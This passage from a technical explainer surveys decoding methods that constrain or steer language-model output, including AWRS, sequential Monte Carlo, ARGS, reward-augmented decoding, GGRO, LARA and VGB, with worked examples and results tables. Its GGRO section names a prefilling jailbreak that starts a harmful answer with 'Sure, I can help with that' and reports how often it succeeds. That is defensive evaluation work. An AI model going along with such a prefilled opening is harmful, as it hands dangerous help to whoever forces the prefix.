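| Adaptive rejection | 2.9 | 91 |

Adaptive rejection saves the most computation when a few forbidden tokens hold nearly all the probability. Lipkin and colleagues report that this is usually the case, because even when a language model's most likely token is forbidden, the model often gives allowed tokens more probability than arbitrary forbidden ones.

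Masking is practical for rules that software can compile in advance, including many grammars, but it is very slow when the check is an arbitrary program. In a test with complex text patterns, masking took 6.91 seconds per example and adaptive rejection took 0.13 seconds, although both implementations were unoptimised Python.

### Why a correct filter can distort the response

Checking tokens one at a time guarantees that no token breaks the rule, but it doesn't give acceptable responses their correct probabilities. Suppose a response begins with token A with probability 0.9 or token B with probability 0.1. The base model then writes an acceptable ending 1% of the time after A and always after B. (Lipkin and colleagues use almost the same numbers, with 99% after B.)

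The filter allows both first tokens because each can lead to an acceptable response, so A's probability stays at 90%. After A, the filter removes the bad endings, leaving only the rare good ones.

Now suppose the decoder generated complete responses and discarded the unacceptable ones. Out of 1,000 responses, it would keep only 9 of the 900 that begin with A, but all 100 that begin with B. The correct share for A is therefore 9 out of 109, or about 8%.

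Exact sampling from the target multiplies each token's probability by the value of the prefix it creates. With a hard filter, that value is the chance that the base model would complete the prefix acceptably, here 0.01 for A and 1 for B. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls this chance "expected future grammaticality" when the filter enforces a grammar. A token filter replaces every value above zero with 1.

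Lipkin and colleagues give the example of a rule that no word may exceed five characters. The decoder can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but then cannot finish the word. A filter for insults could fail in the same way. It would allow "You are such an", because that could still end politely, and then force an ending to which the base model assigns very low probability.

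Sometimes the response never ends. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) mentions decoders that keep opening brackets without completing a valid text. Decoders that must produce JSON, a structured data format, can write spaces forever because each extra space is allowed. According to *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, this happens more often with smaller models.

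### Using weights to correct the distortion

Each time the filter removes forbidden tokens, it divides the allowed probabilities by $Z$, which makes the response too likely by a factor of $1/Z$. Weighting each response by the product of its $Z$ values, which the filter has already calculated, cancels these factors and corrects the distortion.

In the example, $Z$ is 1 for the first token. For the ending, it is 0.01 after A and 1 after B. The weighted shares are $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$ for A and $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$ for B, which gives A the correct 8%.

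Masking calculates $Z$ as it goes, but rejection doesn't, because it never checks most of the vocabulary. Many rejections suggest a small $Z$, but the obvious estimate, one divided by the number of draws, is too high on average. With simple rejection and $Z = 0.2$, this estimate averages about 0.40.

Adaptive weighted rejection sampling (AWRS), the method of Lipkin and colleagues, gets an unbiased estimate by continuing to draw after it has found its token:

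1. Use adaptive rejection until an allowed token appears. This token joins the response. Let $\psi$ be the total base probability of the tokens rejected so far.
2. Without restoring the rejected tokens, continue drawing until an allowed token appears again. It may be the same one. This second token serves only for the estimate, and the decoder discards it.
3. Let $n$ be the number of tokens rejected in both rounds together, and estimate

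$$\hat{Z} = \frac{1 - \psi}{n + 1}$$

Suppose one forbidden token has probability 0.8 and the allowed tokens share 0.2. There are three possible outcomes:

| When the forbidden token appears | Probability | ψ | n | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the first round | 0.80 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 |
| In the second round | 0.16 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Never | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No single outcome gives the right answer, but the average is $0.08 + 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.2$, exactly $Z$. This is sufficient because the average of a product of independent unbiased estimates equals the product of the true values, though the errors make the weights noisier. In the earlier case with two forbidden tokens, the second round raises the average number of checks only from 2.9 to 4.0.

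### Comparing partial responses in parallel

A weight is useful only for comparing a response with others. Sequential Monte Carlo writes several responses in parallel and uses the weights to move computation towards the more promising ones:

1. Start $M$ empty responses, each with a weight of 1.
2. Add one allowed token to every unfinished response, and multiply its weight by that step's $\hat{Z}$.
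3. If a few responses hold most of the total weight, resample. Draw $M$ responses from the current set with replacement, choosing each with probability proportional to its weight, and then give all of them equal weight.
4. Repeat from step 2 until every response has ended. Return one at random, again in proportion to weight.

To decide when to resample, the decoder calculates the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. This equals $M$ when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when one response has nearly all the weight. *GrammarRL* (2026), which uses AWRS as a comparison method, resamples when this size falls below a third of $M$.

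Suppose nine of 10 responses begin with A and one begins with B. After the second token, each of the nine has a weight of 0.01 and the other has a weight of 1. The effective sample size is only 1.2, so the decoder resamples, and each new copy is of the B response with probability 0.92.

This works only if at least one response begins with B. With 10 responses, all of them begin with A about 35% of the time, and then no weighting can make the decoder choose B. Even with exact values of $Z$, the decoder would return A 60% of the time with 5 responses, 39% with 10 and 10% with 50, compared with the correct 8%.

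Parys and colleagues object to sequential Monte Carlo in general because it reaches the correct distribution only as the number of responses grows without limit, and it doesn't indicate how many are enough. Their alternative, CARS (a different method from CARDS), draws complete responses and discards unacceptable ones, as ordinary rejection sampling does. It also records every forbidden continuation it encounters and subtracts that continuation's probability from later draws.

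In the A/B example, one visit to A reveals all the bad endings there. CARS then lowers the probability of A from 0.9 to 0.08 for the next draw, and every later draw is acceptable. The accepted responses follow the target distribution exactly throughout. Real rules take longer to learn. When generating test files for database software, CARS still rejected 70% to 95% of its draws after 100 samples. CARS helps most when someone wants many responses to the same prompt, which is uncommon in a chat.

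Another option is to propose better candidate tokens. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) does this with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler kind of sequence model, trained on 2 million samples from the base model. With the same number of parallel responses, accuracy was substantially higher than with ordinary token filtering. Preparation took about two to five GPU hours.

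### Accuracy and running time of AWRS

Lipkin and colleagues tested AWRS on five tasks: writing database queries, writing JSON that fits a given specification, stating a planning goal in a formal language, designing molecules, and writing strings that match a pattern. Each cell in the table gives accuracy followed by seconds per example. For molecules, the first figure is a score for resemblance to known drugs instead of accuracy.

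| Task | Unfiltered | Token filter only | Filter whole responses | Filter after each token | AWRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.53 / 0.8 | 0.57 / 1.1 | 0.60 / 2.8 | 0.60 / 2.9 | 0.61 / 5.3 |
| JSON | 0.68 / 2.4 | 0.78 / 3.8 | 0.85 / 6.2 | 0.87 / 6.3 | 0.90 / 10.5 |
| Planning goals | 0.03 / 1.1 | 0.18 / 0.8 | 0.21 / 4.6 | 0.48 / 3.2 | 0.53 / 2.6 |
| Molecules | 0.15 / 0.5 | 0.57 / 0.6 | 0.54 / 2.0 | 0.55 / 2.0 | 0.57 / 1.5 |
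| Patterns | 0.57 / 0.10 | 0.99 / 0.13 | 0.78 / 0.28 | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.99 / 0.36 |

The token filter uses adaptive rejection without weights and produces one response. AWRS combines the weighted version of adaptive rejection with sequential Monte Carlo and runs 5 responses in parallel. The other two methods each run 10. One checks only complete responses, and the other lets the base model choose each token freely, then drops partial responses that have broken the rule.

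Weighting helped most with planning goals, where accuracy nearly tripled compared with the token filter. For database queries, AWRS and filtering whole responses differed in accuracy by well within the margin of error, and AWRS took almost twice as long. Lipkin and colleagues say AWRS is faster than earlier sequential Monte Carlo methods for a given accuracy, based on runs with varying numbers of parallel responses, but at the settings in the table it was slower on three of the five tasks.

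Weighting didn't improve the results for molecules and patterns. Lipkin and colleagues attribute this to the filters in these tasks, which allow a prefix only if some valid ending exists, so the decoder never reaches a dead end. But the filter in the A/B example also meets that condition and still distorts the output badly. A simpler explanation for patterns is that any matching string counts as correct, so a distorted choice among matching strings doesn't affect accuracy.

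All five tasks have formal constraints that a program can check, and none tests a learned human preference. This difference affects the correction as well as the check. Sequential Monte Carlo can tolerate a filter that accepts a prefix that has no good ending, because later weights will penalize it, but it can't recover when the filter rejects a prefix that does have one, because no response with that prefix is left to weight.

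A program that checks text against a grammar can avoid this error, but a reward model with a cutoff can't reliably do so. In the flight example, a cutoff of 1 would remove the blunt opening from every parallel response. Sequential Monte Carlo can also use graded values instead of a strict rule, but this requires training a model to estimate them, which Lipkin and colleagues regard as expensive.

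## Steering by reweighting the next token

Steering uses the full value of a learned preference score, whereas a cutoff keeps only whether the score passes a threshold. The decoder adds $w s(v)$ to the log-probability of each candidate token $v$, where $s(v)$ is the token's score and $w$ is a weight. This multiplies the token's probability by $e^{w s(v)}$, and the decoder then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The samples follow the target distribution exactly if $s$ is $\beta \log V$ and $w$ is $1/\beta$, while other scores only approximate it.

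Suppose the refund answer so far is "You" and three candidates remain:

| Candidate | Base probability | Score | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| should | 0.6 | −1 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| can | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| deserve | 0.1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

At $w = 1$, "can" becomes the most likely token, which seems a reasonable compromise between the two models. At $w = 3$, the decoder usually picks "deserve", which the base model would choose one time in ten, even though its score is only half a point higher than that of "can". If the decoder makes choices like this at every position, the response becomes a string of words that are unlikely under the base model, and such text tends to read badly.

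A large $w$ also magnifies scoring errors. If the scorer overrates a token by 1 point, the token's odds rise by a factor of 2.7 at $w = 1$ and 20 at $w = 3$.

The choice depends only on differences between the candidates' scores, so the arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards and the higher scores of longer prefixes don't affect it.

### The same distribution as rejection

Reweighting and rejection can produce the same distribution over next tokens. Let $V(v)$ be the value of the prefix that token $v$ creates, and $V_{\max}$ the highest such value. Suppose a decoder draws tokens from the base model and accepts each with probability $V(v)/V_{\max}$. As with whole responses, the maximum cancels, so accepted tokens appear in proportion to $\pi_{\text{base}}(v)V(v)$, just as they do when reweighting by $V$. The argument works for any positive weights, including $e^{w s(v)}$.

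Reweighting scores every candidate once, while rejection scores only the tokens it draws. In the example, rejection needs 2.8 draws on average at $w = 1$ and 5.9 at $w = 3$. That saves little or nothing with three candidates, but with 50 it would save most of the scoring. However, reweighting can score all candidates in parallel and doesn't require $V_{\max}$, whereas rejection requires guessing a cap, with the same consequences as for whole responses.

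### ARGS

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) applies an ordinary reward model to every token. The decoder takes the $k$ most probable tokens, appends each to the text, scores the results and adds $w$ times the score to the base model's output for that token. The greedy version always picks the token with the highest total. The stochastic version divides the totals by a temperature of 0.7 before sampling. This scales up both the base model's output and the reward term, so an ARGS weight of 1.5 acts like a weight of 2.1 in the general rule.

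The main test set $k = 10$ and $w = 1.5$ and used LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF. Diversity measures how rarely a response repeats short phrases, and coherence measures how close its meaning is to the prompt's.

| Method | Average reward | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 5.73 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Top-k sampling | 5.48 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| ARGS, greedy | 6.87 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
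| ARGS, stochastic | 6.56 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

Khanov and colleagues report a 19.56% gain in reward over greedy decoding. The percentage means little because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every reward would leave the model's preferences unchanged but shrink the gain to about 7%. The same reward model also both steered the decoding and scored the results.

GPT-4 judged ARGS better than or equal to greedy decoding in 64.33% of 300 comparisons, but greedy decoding is a weak baseline. In one example, its response includes the same question about strings of lights three times. Against top-k sampling, ARGS was judged better or equal in 54.33% of comparisons. It therefore lost the other 45.67%, and if more than about 9% of the comparisons were ties, it lost more often than it won.

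ARGS can be repetitive too. Its answer to a question about winter gloves recommends leather ones, then begins seven sentences in a row with "They are also". Each sentence adds more praise for the gloves, and a reward model that scores one more token at a time may give such additions high scores.

Raising $w$ increased the average reward up to a point, after which the reward fell. Khanov and colleagues suggest that a high weight favours short-term rewards over the quality of the whole response. This could happen when the score ranks two prefixes in the wrong order, because raising $w$ then moves the output further from the target. In the flight example, raising $w$ from 1 to 3 would increase the sympathetic opening's share under ARGS from 73% to 95%, while its share in the corresponding target distribution would fall from 32% to 2%.

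### Reward-augmented decoding

Scoring 20 candidates at every position takes a lot of computation if the scorer rereads the whole text for each one. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) reduces this computation with a one-directional scorer, whose internal result for each token doesn't depend on later tokens. Adding a token leaves the earlier results unchanged, so the decoder can store them and process only the new token. For a 100-token response with 20 candidates per position, the scorer processes 2,000 tokens instead of about 100,000.

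The scorer was GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters. Deng and Raffel trained it to predict a rating of the complete text from each of the text's prefixes, so it was a simple value function. In the main test, it steered GPT-2 Large away from toxic language. GPT-2 Large wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and the prompt counted as a failure if a separate classifier classified any of the 25 as toxic.

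The test also measured perplexity, which is high when another language model finds the text improbable. If that model gave every token a probability of 0.6, the perplexity would be 1.7, and at 0.1 it would be 10. Each cell gives the percentage of failures followed by perplexity:

| Steering weight | GPT-2 Large, k = 20 | GPT-2 Large, k = 50 | LLaMA 65B, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 / 11.3 | 25.7 / 11.3 | 21.5 / 10.4 |
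| 20 | 4.2 / 12.6 | 3.5 / 17.0 | 13.9 / 11.3 |
| 100 | 0.5 / 13.7 | 0.4 / 19.0 | 8.1 / 12.3 |
| 200 | 0.2 / 15.9 | 0.1 / 23.6 | 5.5 / 14.6 |
| 300 | 0.1 / 20.0 | 0.1 / 32.8 | not tested |
| 500 | not tested | not tested | 1.9 / 28.6 |

These weights are much larger than ARGS's 1.5 because they multiply scores between 0 and 1, so the weights can't be compared directly. At a weight of 300, a difference of 0.01 between two tokens' scores changes their odds by a factor of 20.

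Increasing the weight has diminishing returns. With GPT-2 Large and $k = 20$, a weight of 20 removes most of the failures and raises perplexity by 1.3. Increasing the weight from 200 to 300 lowers the failure rate by another 0.1 percentage points and raises perplexity by 4. Strong steering raises perplexity more when the candidate list is longer, because the list contains more improbable tokens that a high score can promote. Between weights of 20 and 300, perplexity rises by 7 with $k = 20$ and by 16 with $k = 50$.

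Steering worked less well on LLaMA 65B. Deng and Raffel suspect this is because the scorer was built on GPT-2 Small, whose tokeniser splits words into different tokens than LLaMA's does, so the scorer's input was unlike its training data. They recommend using a scorer from the base model's own family. The small scorer added only about 3% to the computation for LLaMA 65B, but more than tripled it for GPT-2 Large.

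### Controlled Decoding and GenARM

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) describes using a value function either to steer single tokens or to choose between longer pieces of text. The token-wise rule reweights each candidate by its predicted final reward. In the flight example, at $w = 1$, it chooses the sympathetic opening 55% of the time. That is closer than ARGS to the target's 32%, but it still wrongly favors that opening.

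The block-wise rule chooses among $K$ continuations of $M$ tokens at a time, much as AdaSearch does, but ranks them by predicted value. This is best-of-N when each block is as long as the response. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* reports that shorter blocks reach similar rewards with a much smaller $K$. The base model generates each block without interference, which protects fluency within the block. The output doesn't follow the target distribution, which the method isn't designed to match.

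GenARM's second language model scores the entire vocabulary in a single run, so the decoder doesn't have to append candidates one by one. The scores are log-probabilities, which have no lower limit, so a token to which the second model gives almost no probability is effectively banned, even if the base model gives it a high probability. In reward-augmented decoding, the scores differ by at most 1, so a weight of 3 can change the odds between two tokens by at most a factor of about 20.

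In 2026, Chittepu and colleagues built a value function with the same one-run design and compared it with ARGS and PARGS. The value function performed best, which they attribute to its being trained to predict what an unfinished text will lead to. Yet separate reward models rated Llama-3.2-3B's responses as less helpful, though more harmless, under all three methods than without steering. The weight may be part of the reason, because they used $w = 2$ for every method, and the same weight can have a mild effect with one scorer and a severe effect with another.

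### Steering only where the model is uncertain

At most positions, the base model is confident enough that reweighting changes little. If two candidates are equally likely and one scores a point higher, a weight of 1 raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.73. If the base model gives the higher-scoring candidate a probability of only 0.02, the same point raises it to 0.05. A decoder could therefore skip reweighting where the base model is confident and lose little of the effect.

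*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) builds on this idea, citing earlier findings that alignment failures tend to occur where a model is uncertain. Its method, GGRO, measures uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token distribution and intervenes only when the entropy exceeds a threshold. For safety and helpfulness, the threshold was 1.5, about the entropy of an even choice among four or five tokens.

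At each such position, the decoder works as follows:

1. Let the base model continue, always taking its most probable token, until entropy next exceeds the threshold. This text is one candidate segment.
2. Score the segment with an ordinary reward model and compute the gradient of the score with respect to the tokens. The gradient estimates how much the reward would change if a different token stood in a given place.
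3. Choose the token that the gradient indicates would raise the reward most at the start of the segment. This is the nudging token.
4. Put the nudging token at the start, let the base model write the rest of the segment again, and return to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, usually eight, keep the candidate segment with the highest reward.

The gradient covers the whole vocabulary at once, so the reward model doesn't have to score each token separately. But it is a local estimate, so it may be inaccurate for a change as large as replacing one word with another. The decoder makes its final choice among complete segments, so it can discard those where the adjustments turned out badly.

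GGRO's published rule for choosing a nudging token leaves out the base model's probabilities, which the reweighting formula includes. GGRO can therefore begin a segment with a word that the base model would almost never choose. This is its main advantage over methods that sample from the base model, but it can also make the text less fluent.

Lin and Zhang used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model. They tested safety with a prefilling attack, which starts the response to a harmful request with "Sure, I can help with that." XSTest contains harmless questions that a model might wrongly refuse. Gemini-2.5-Pro rated the helpfulness of HH-RLHF responses from 1 to 10. The last column is accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

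| Method | Successful attacks (%) | Refusals on XSTest (%) | Helpfulness rating | MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 54.0 | 6.0 | 8.03 | 44.1 |
| ARGS, greedy | 43.1 | 4.0 | 8.12 | 51.4 |
| CARDS | 35.6 | 4.4 | 8.41 | 50.3 |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3 | 0.4 | 8.67 | 52.5 |
| GGRO | 26.2 | 3.6 | 8.75 | 54.0 |

GGRO's strongest result is on safety. It stopped more attacks than best-of-64 and refused no more harmless questions than the unsteered model did, though best-of-64 refused even fewer. The two were about equally helpful. When the judge directly compared their responses to 150 prompts, GGRO won 45.3% and lost 44.7%. The MMLU-Pro test had 210 questions, so a lead of 1.5 points is about three questions.

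Ablations show which parts of the method improve safety. When the decoder sampled candidate segments from the base model without nudging them, the attack success rate rose from 26% to 38%, while MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. Choosing positions by the probability of the top token instead of by entropy gave an attack success rate of 32%.

The threshold mattered as much as the gradient. On the first 100 harmful prompts, the results were:

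| Entropy threshold | Nudging tokens (% of response) | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.2 | 25 |
| 1.0 | 13.8 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 9.7 | 26 |
| 2.0 | 6.3 | 38 |
| 2.5 | 3.1 | 38 |

Selective steering worked about as well with one nudging token in ten as with one in six, but not with one in sixteen. The suitable threshold also depends on the model, and the researchers lowered it to 1.0 for Qwen3-8B. An entropy trigger can't help when the base model assigns high probability to a harmful continuation, because entropy is then too low to trigger a check.

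### Balancing helpfulness against harm

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, and Zhang and colleagues set the balance between the two scores by hand in MARA. Chittepu and colleagues derive the balance from a limit on harm in Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA). LARA steers decoding with $r - \lambda c$, where a reward model $r$ scores helpfulness, a cost model $c$ scores harm, and the weight $\lambda$ sets the balance.

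The developer sets a budget $b$ and asks for the distribution that maximises average reward minus the usual KL penalty, on condition that the average cost is at most $b$. For any fixed $\lambda$, the solution, $\pi_\lambda$, is the target distribution with $r - \lambda c$ in place of the reward. The right $\lambda$ minimises a function of one variable,

$$g(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right] + \lambda b$$

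Its slope is $b$ minus the average cost under $\pi_\lambda$. If the average cost is over budget, the slope is negative and $\lambda$ should rise. The second derivative is the average variance of the cost divided by $\beta$, which is never negative, so raising $\lambda$ never raises the average cost. Binary search can therefore find $\lambda$ by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

Suppose a user asks how to remove a wasps' nest. The base model gives detailed but dangerous advice with probability 0.5 (reward 2, cost 2), safe advice with probability 0.3 (reward 1, cost −1) and a refusal with probability 0.2 (reward 0, cost −2). At $\beta = 1$:

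| λ | Dangerous advice | Safe advice | Refusal | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 1.74 | 1.31 |
| 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 1.21 | about 0 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.77 | −0.99 |

With a budget of 0, LARA would set $\lambda = 0.53$. The average cost then meets the budget even though 39% of the responses are still dangerous, because the safe answers and refusals offset them. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on average cost can miss rare but severe failures.

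To estimate $\lambda$, they sampled 20 responses from the base model for each of 2,000 prompts and scored them for helpfulness and harm. They then repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of this data and took the 97.5th percentile of the results as a conservative estimate. The repeated searches took about two minutes.

Their theorem says that the estimate is, with high probability, close to the best $\lambda$. It assumes that:

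- rewards and costs are bounded;
- some distribution over the base model's possible responses has an average cost below the budget;
- the best $\lambda$ lies inside the search interval, and $g$ curves upward by at least a fixed amount throughout it;
- the calibration prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the system will receive.

Even when all of these hold, the bound is very loose. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, $\beta$ is 1 and the search runs from 0 to 1, the theorem's condition requires at least about nine million responses per prompt. The theorem explains why more data should help, but it gives no useful bound on the error of an estimate from 20 responses.

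The theorem is also about $\lambda$, but the developer cares about the cost of the responses. For the responses, Chittepu and colleagues claim an exact interpretation when the decoder selects complete responses, as best-of-N does, and call the method a heuristic when it steers tokens. The first claim holds for a sampler that follows $\pi_\lambda$, which best-of-N generally doesn't.

In tests, best-of-20 nonetheless stayed close to the budget. With Llama-3.2-3B and a budget of −4, $\lambda$ was 0.605 and the average cost was −4.13. Whenever the budget required a penalty, the average cost was between 0.02 and 0.14 below it. However, the budget is hard to interpret because the cost model's zero point is also arbitrary.

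The benefit also depended on which models judged the outputs. Separate reward and cost models rated best-of-20 outputs as very harmful at $\lambda = 0$ and much less harmful at the calibrated value. GPT-4o-mini's ratings differed little between the two values. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models, and Chittepu and colleagues argue that it was rating overall quality twice. That is plausible, but the evidence for the improvement then depends on models of the same kind as those that selected the outputs.

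### When the base model rarely offers a good token

Even when a token survives truncation, reweighting may need a large $w$ to make it likely. If the base model assigns probability 0.99 to a harmful continuation and 0.0001 to the start of a refusal, the two become equally likely only when the refusal's score advantage times $w$ reaches 9.2. A weight large enough to do this would equally boost any other improbable token that the scorer overrates by as much.

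To measure how far steering can go against the base model, Deng and Raffel steered GPT-2 Large towards positive text on prompts that it otherwise always continued negatively. With 20 candidates per position, 20% of the continuations were positive at a steering weight of 10, 44% at 30 and 53% at 60, while perplexity rose from 13 to 25. With 50 candidates, a weight of 60 made 64% positive, at a perplexity of 39. The later gains were smaller and reduced fluency more.

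GGRO can insert a token that truncation would have removed, but the base model still generates everything after it. When Lin and Zhang repeated the prefilling attack on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a weaker reward model, 67.8% of attacks succeeded without steering and 59.4% with GGRO. CARDS, which only samples from the base model, did almost as well at 60.5%.

LARA is also limited by the responses its base model produces. With Llama-3.2-3B, tightening the budget from −4 to −4.25 raised $\lambda$ from 0.6 to 1.7, and tightening it to −4.5 raised $\lambda$ to 17.4, where helpfulness hardly affects the choice. At −5, Chittepu and colleagues found that no value of $\lambda$ could meet the budget with the responses this model produces.

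## Going back and regenerating

With backtracking, a decoder can delete text it has already accepted and regenerate from an earlier point. This can remove visible mistakes that resampling the latest segment would leave in place. It can also stop small scoring errors from adding up over a long response.

### How small scoring errors build up

A decoder with an exact value function (the expectation of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the base model's completions of a prefix) could sample from the target distribution one token at a time and never go back. Trained value functions have errors, though, and Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which an error that is small at every prefix ruins the output as a whole.

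The base model writes strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, each with probability 1/3, and a string is acceptable only if it contains no *c*. In the target distribution, each letter is therefore *a* or *b* with equal probability. The estimated value function is correct except that it overestimates the value of every prefix ending in *a* by, say, 10%. A decoder that reweights by this estimate never writes *c*, but it chooses *a* with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524, instead of 0.5.

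This bias is negligible in a single letter. Over $H$ letters, however, it shifts the expected number of a's in proportion to $H$, while the random variation in that number grows only with $\sqrt{H}$. The total variation distance between the output and the target therefore grows roughly with $\sqrt{H}$ until it nears its maximum of 1:

| Length of string | Distance from the target |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 |
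| 100 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 |

Errors accumulate because the decoder uses each value estimate once, to choose a letter, and can't undo the choice. The estimates are no worse for long strings than for short ones.

Their other example uses the strings of 0s and 1s described earlier, where the target multiplies a string's probability by $e$ for each 1 it contains. The value function gives each prefix the value of the prefix one token shorter. Its values are off by at most a factor of 1.9. But both candidates for the next token get the same score, so the decoder samples from the base model and generates 1s 50% of the time instead of the target's 73%.

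A reward model could be late in the same way if it lowers a misleading sentence's score only after the next sentence makes the mistake obvious. A decoder that can go back can still use the late score as information about earlier text, even though the score doesn't help it choose the next token.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that this growth in error doesn't occur when an imperfect value function is consistent, meaning that its estimates are the exact values for some other reward. Value functions trained by regression generally aren't consistent. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, prove that a decoder can't get arbitrarily close to the target if it extends a single response under the guidance of an imperfect value function, with no later correction.

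### VGB: a random walk that can go backwards

Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, treats all possible prefixes as a tree. The empty prefix is the root, and finished responses are the leaves. A prefix's children are its one-token extensions, and its parent is the prefix one token shorter. The decoder moves through the tree at random:

1. Start at the empty prefix.
2. With probability 1/2, stay put for this step.
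3. Otherwise, give each neighbouring prefix a weight. A child's weight is the base model's probability for the added token multiplied by the child's estimated value. The parent's weight is the estimated value of the current prefix. Move to a neighbour with probability proportional to its weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. If the walk ends at a finished response, return it. If not, start again.

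The empty prefix has no parent, and the walk can leave a finished response only by going back. It stays put half the time so that it doesn't alternate forever between prefixes of odd and even length.

In the flight example, suppose we estimate each opening's value using the reward model's score for the opening alone. The estimates are 4.48 for the sympathetic opening and 1.65 for the blunt one, but the true values are 3.19 and 6.73. Each opening leads in one step to one of its two endings, and the final rewards are exact.

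At the sympathetic opening, going back has a weight of 4.48 and the two endings have a combined weight of 3.19, so when the decoder moves, it goes back 58% of the time. At the blunt opening, the corresponding weights are 1.65 and 6.73, so it goes back 20% of the time.

| Opening | Chosen from the start | Chance of going back | Long-run share of finished responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
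| Blunt | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The decoder still tries the overrated opening more often, but it also abandons that opening more often, so in the long run the finished responses occur in exactly the target's proportions.

### Why the finished responses come out right

The reason is that the weight for moving between a prefix and its parent is the same in both directions. To see this, multiply all the weights at each prefix by the base model's probability for that prefix, which doesn't change the chance of any move. The weight for going back from $y_{\le t}$ to its parent becomes

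$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y_{\le t} \mid x)\, \hat{V}(x, y_{\le t})$$

where $\hat V$ is the estimated value. The weight for going forward from the parent is $\pi_{\text{base}}(y_{<t} \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\hat V(x, y_{\le t})$, which is the same number. A random walk of this kind, called reversible, visits each prefix in proportion to the total weight of its connections.

A finished response has only one connection, to its parent. If its final reward is exact, the weight of that connection is $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, which is the target distribution before normalisation. Errors in the values of unfinished prefixes change how long the walk spends on them but not the relative frequencies of finished responses. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models that fill in masked tokens, and *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets*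 (2026) extends it to continuous outputs such as images.

The requirement for exact final rewards is easy to meet if the reward model defines the target, because the decoder can use that model to score any finished response. The algorithm then reproduces any flaws in the reward model as accurately as the rest of the target.

### The guarantee and its cost

Rohatgi and colleagues' main theorem assumes exact final rewards and a value estimate within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$ of the truth at every prefix. The number of steps the walk needs is then proportional to

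$$H^2 (1+\varepsilon)^4 \log(1/\delta)$$

apart from smaller logarithmic factors. If the walk ends at a finished response, the distribution of that response is within a total variation distance $\delta$ of the target. The chance of ending at a finished response is at least $1/(8(1+\varepsilon)H)$, so the decoder may have to repeat the walk about $H$ times, which brings the total to about $H^3$ steps.

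The $H^2$ arises because the walk has no tendency to move forward. With exact values, the weights of a prefix's children add up to the value of the prefix itself, so the decoder goes back as often as it goes forward. A walk like this takes about $H^2$ steps to cover a distance of $H$. For 100 tokens, it takes on the order of 10,000 steps to cover that distance and a million to obtain a finished response, while ordinary generation takes 100. Giving the walk a higher chance of staying at finished responses would reduce the total to about $H^2$. Each step can also add a whole segment instead of a token, and for a response of 10 segments $H^2$ is only 100.

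The decoder must also choose among all possible continuations at each step. It can score the whole vocabulary when each continuation is a single token, but with segments it has to use rejection sampling. Zhu and Lu point out that this requires an advance estimate of how far the target's probabilities can exceed the base model's.

The assumption about the value function may be hard to satisfy for long responses. Zhu and Lu measure a value function by its Bellman error, which reflects how far a prefix's value is from the average value one step later under the base model. Errors of 1% per step, all in the same direction, would multiply to a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 steps. Their results for sequential Monte Carlo, which generates several responses in parallel, require the Bellman error to shrink in proportion to one over the number of steps.

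A second theorem from Rohatgi and colleagues allows errors in the final rewards and requires the value estimates to be accurate only on average, over prefixes drawn from the target. Its guarantee is much weaker, limiting only how much rarer typical responses under the target can be in the output. With 100 tokens, and excluding the least favourable 10% of responses, the limit is a factor of 48,000 even when $\varepsilon$ is zero. The number of steps grows as $H^5$. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can give a useful guarantee under some weaker conditions, including a small average squared error in $\beta \log \hat{V}$.

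### Tests on brackets and Python

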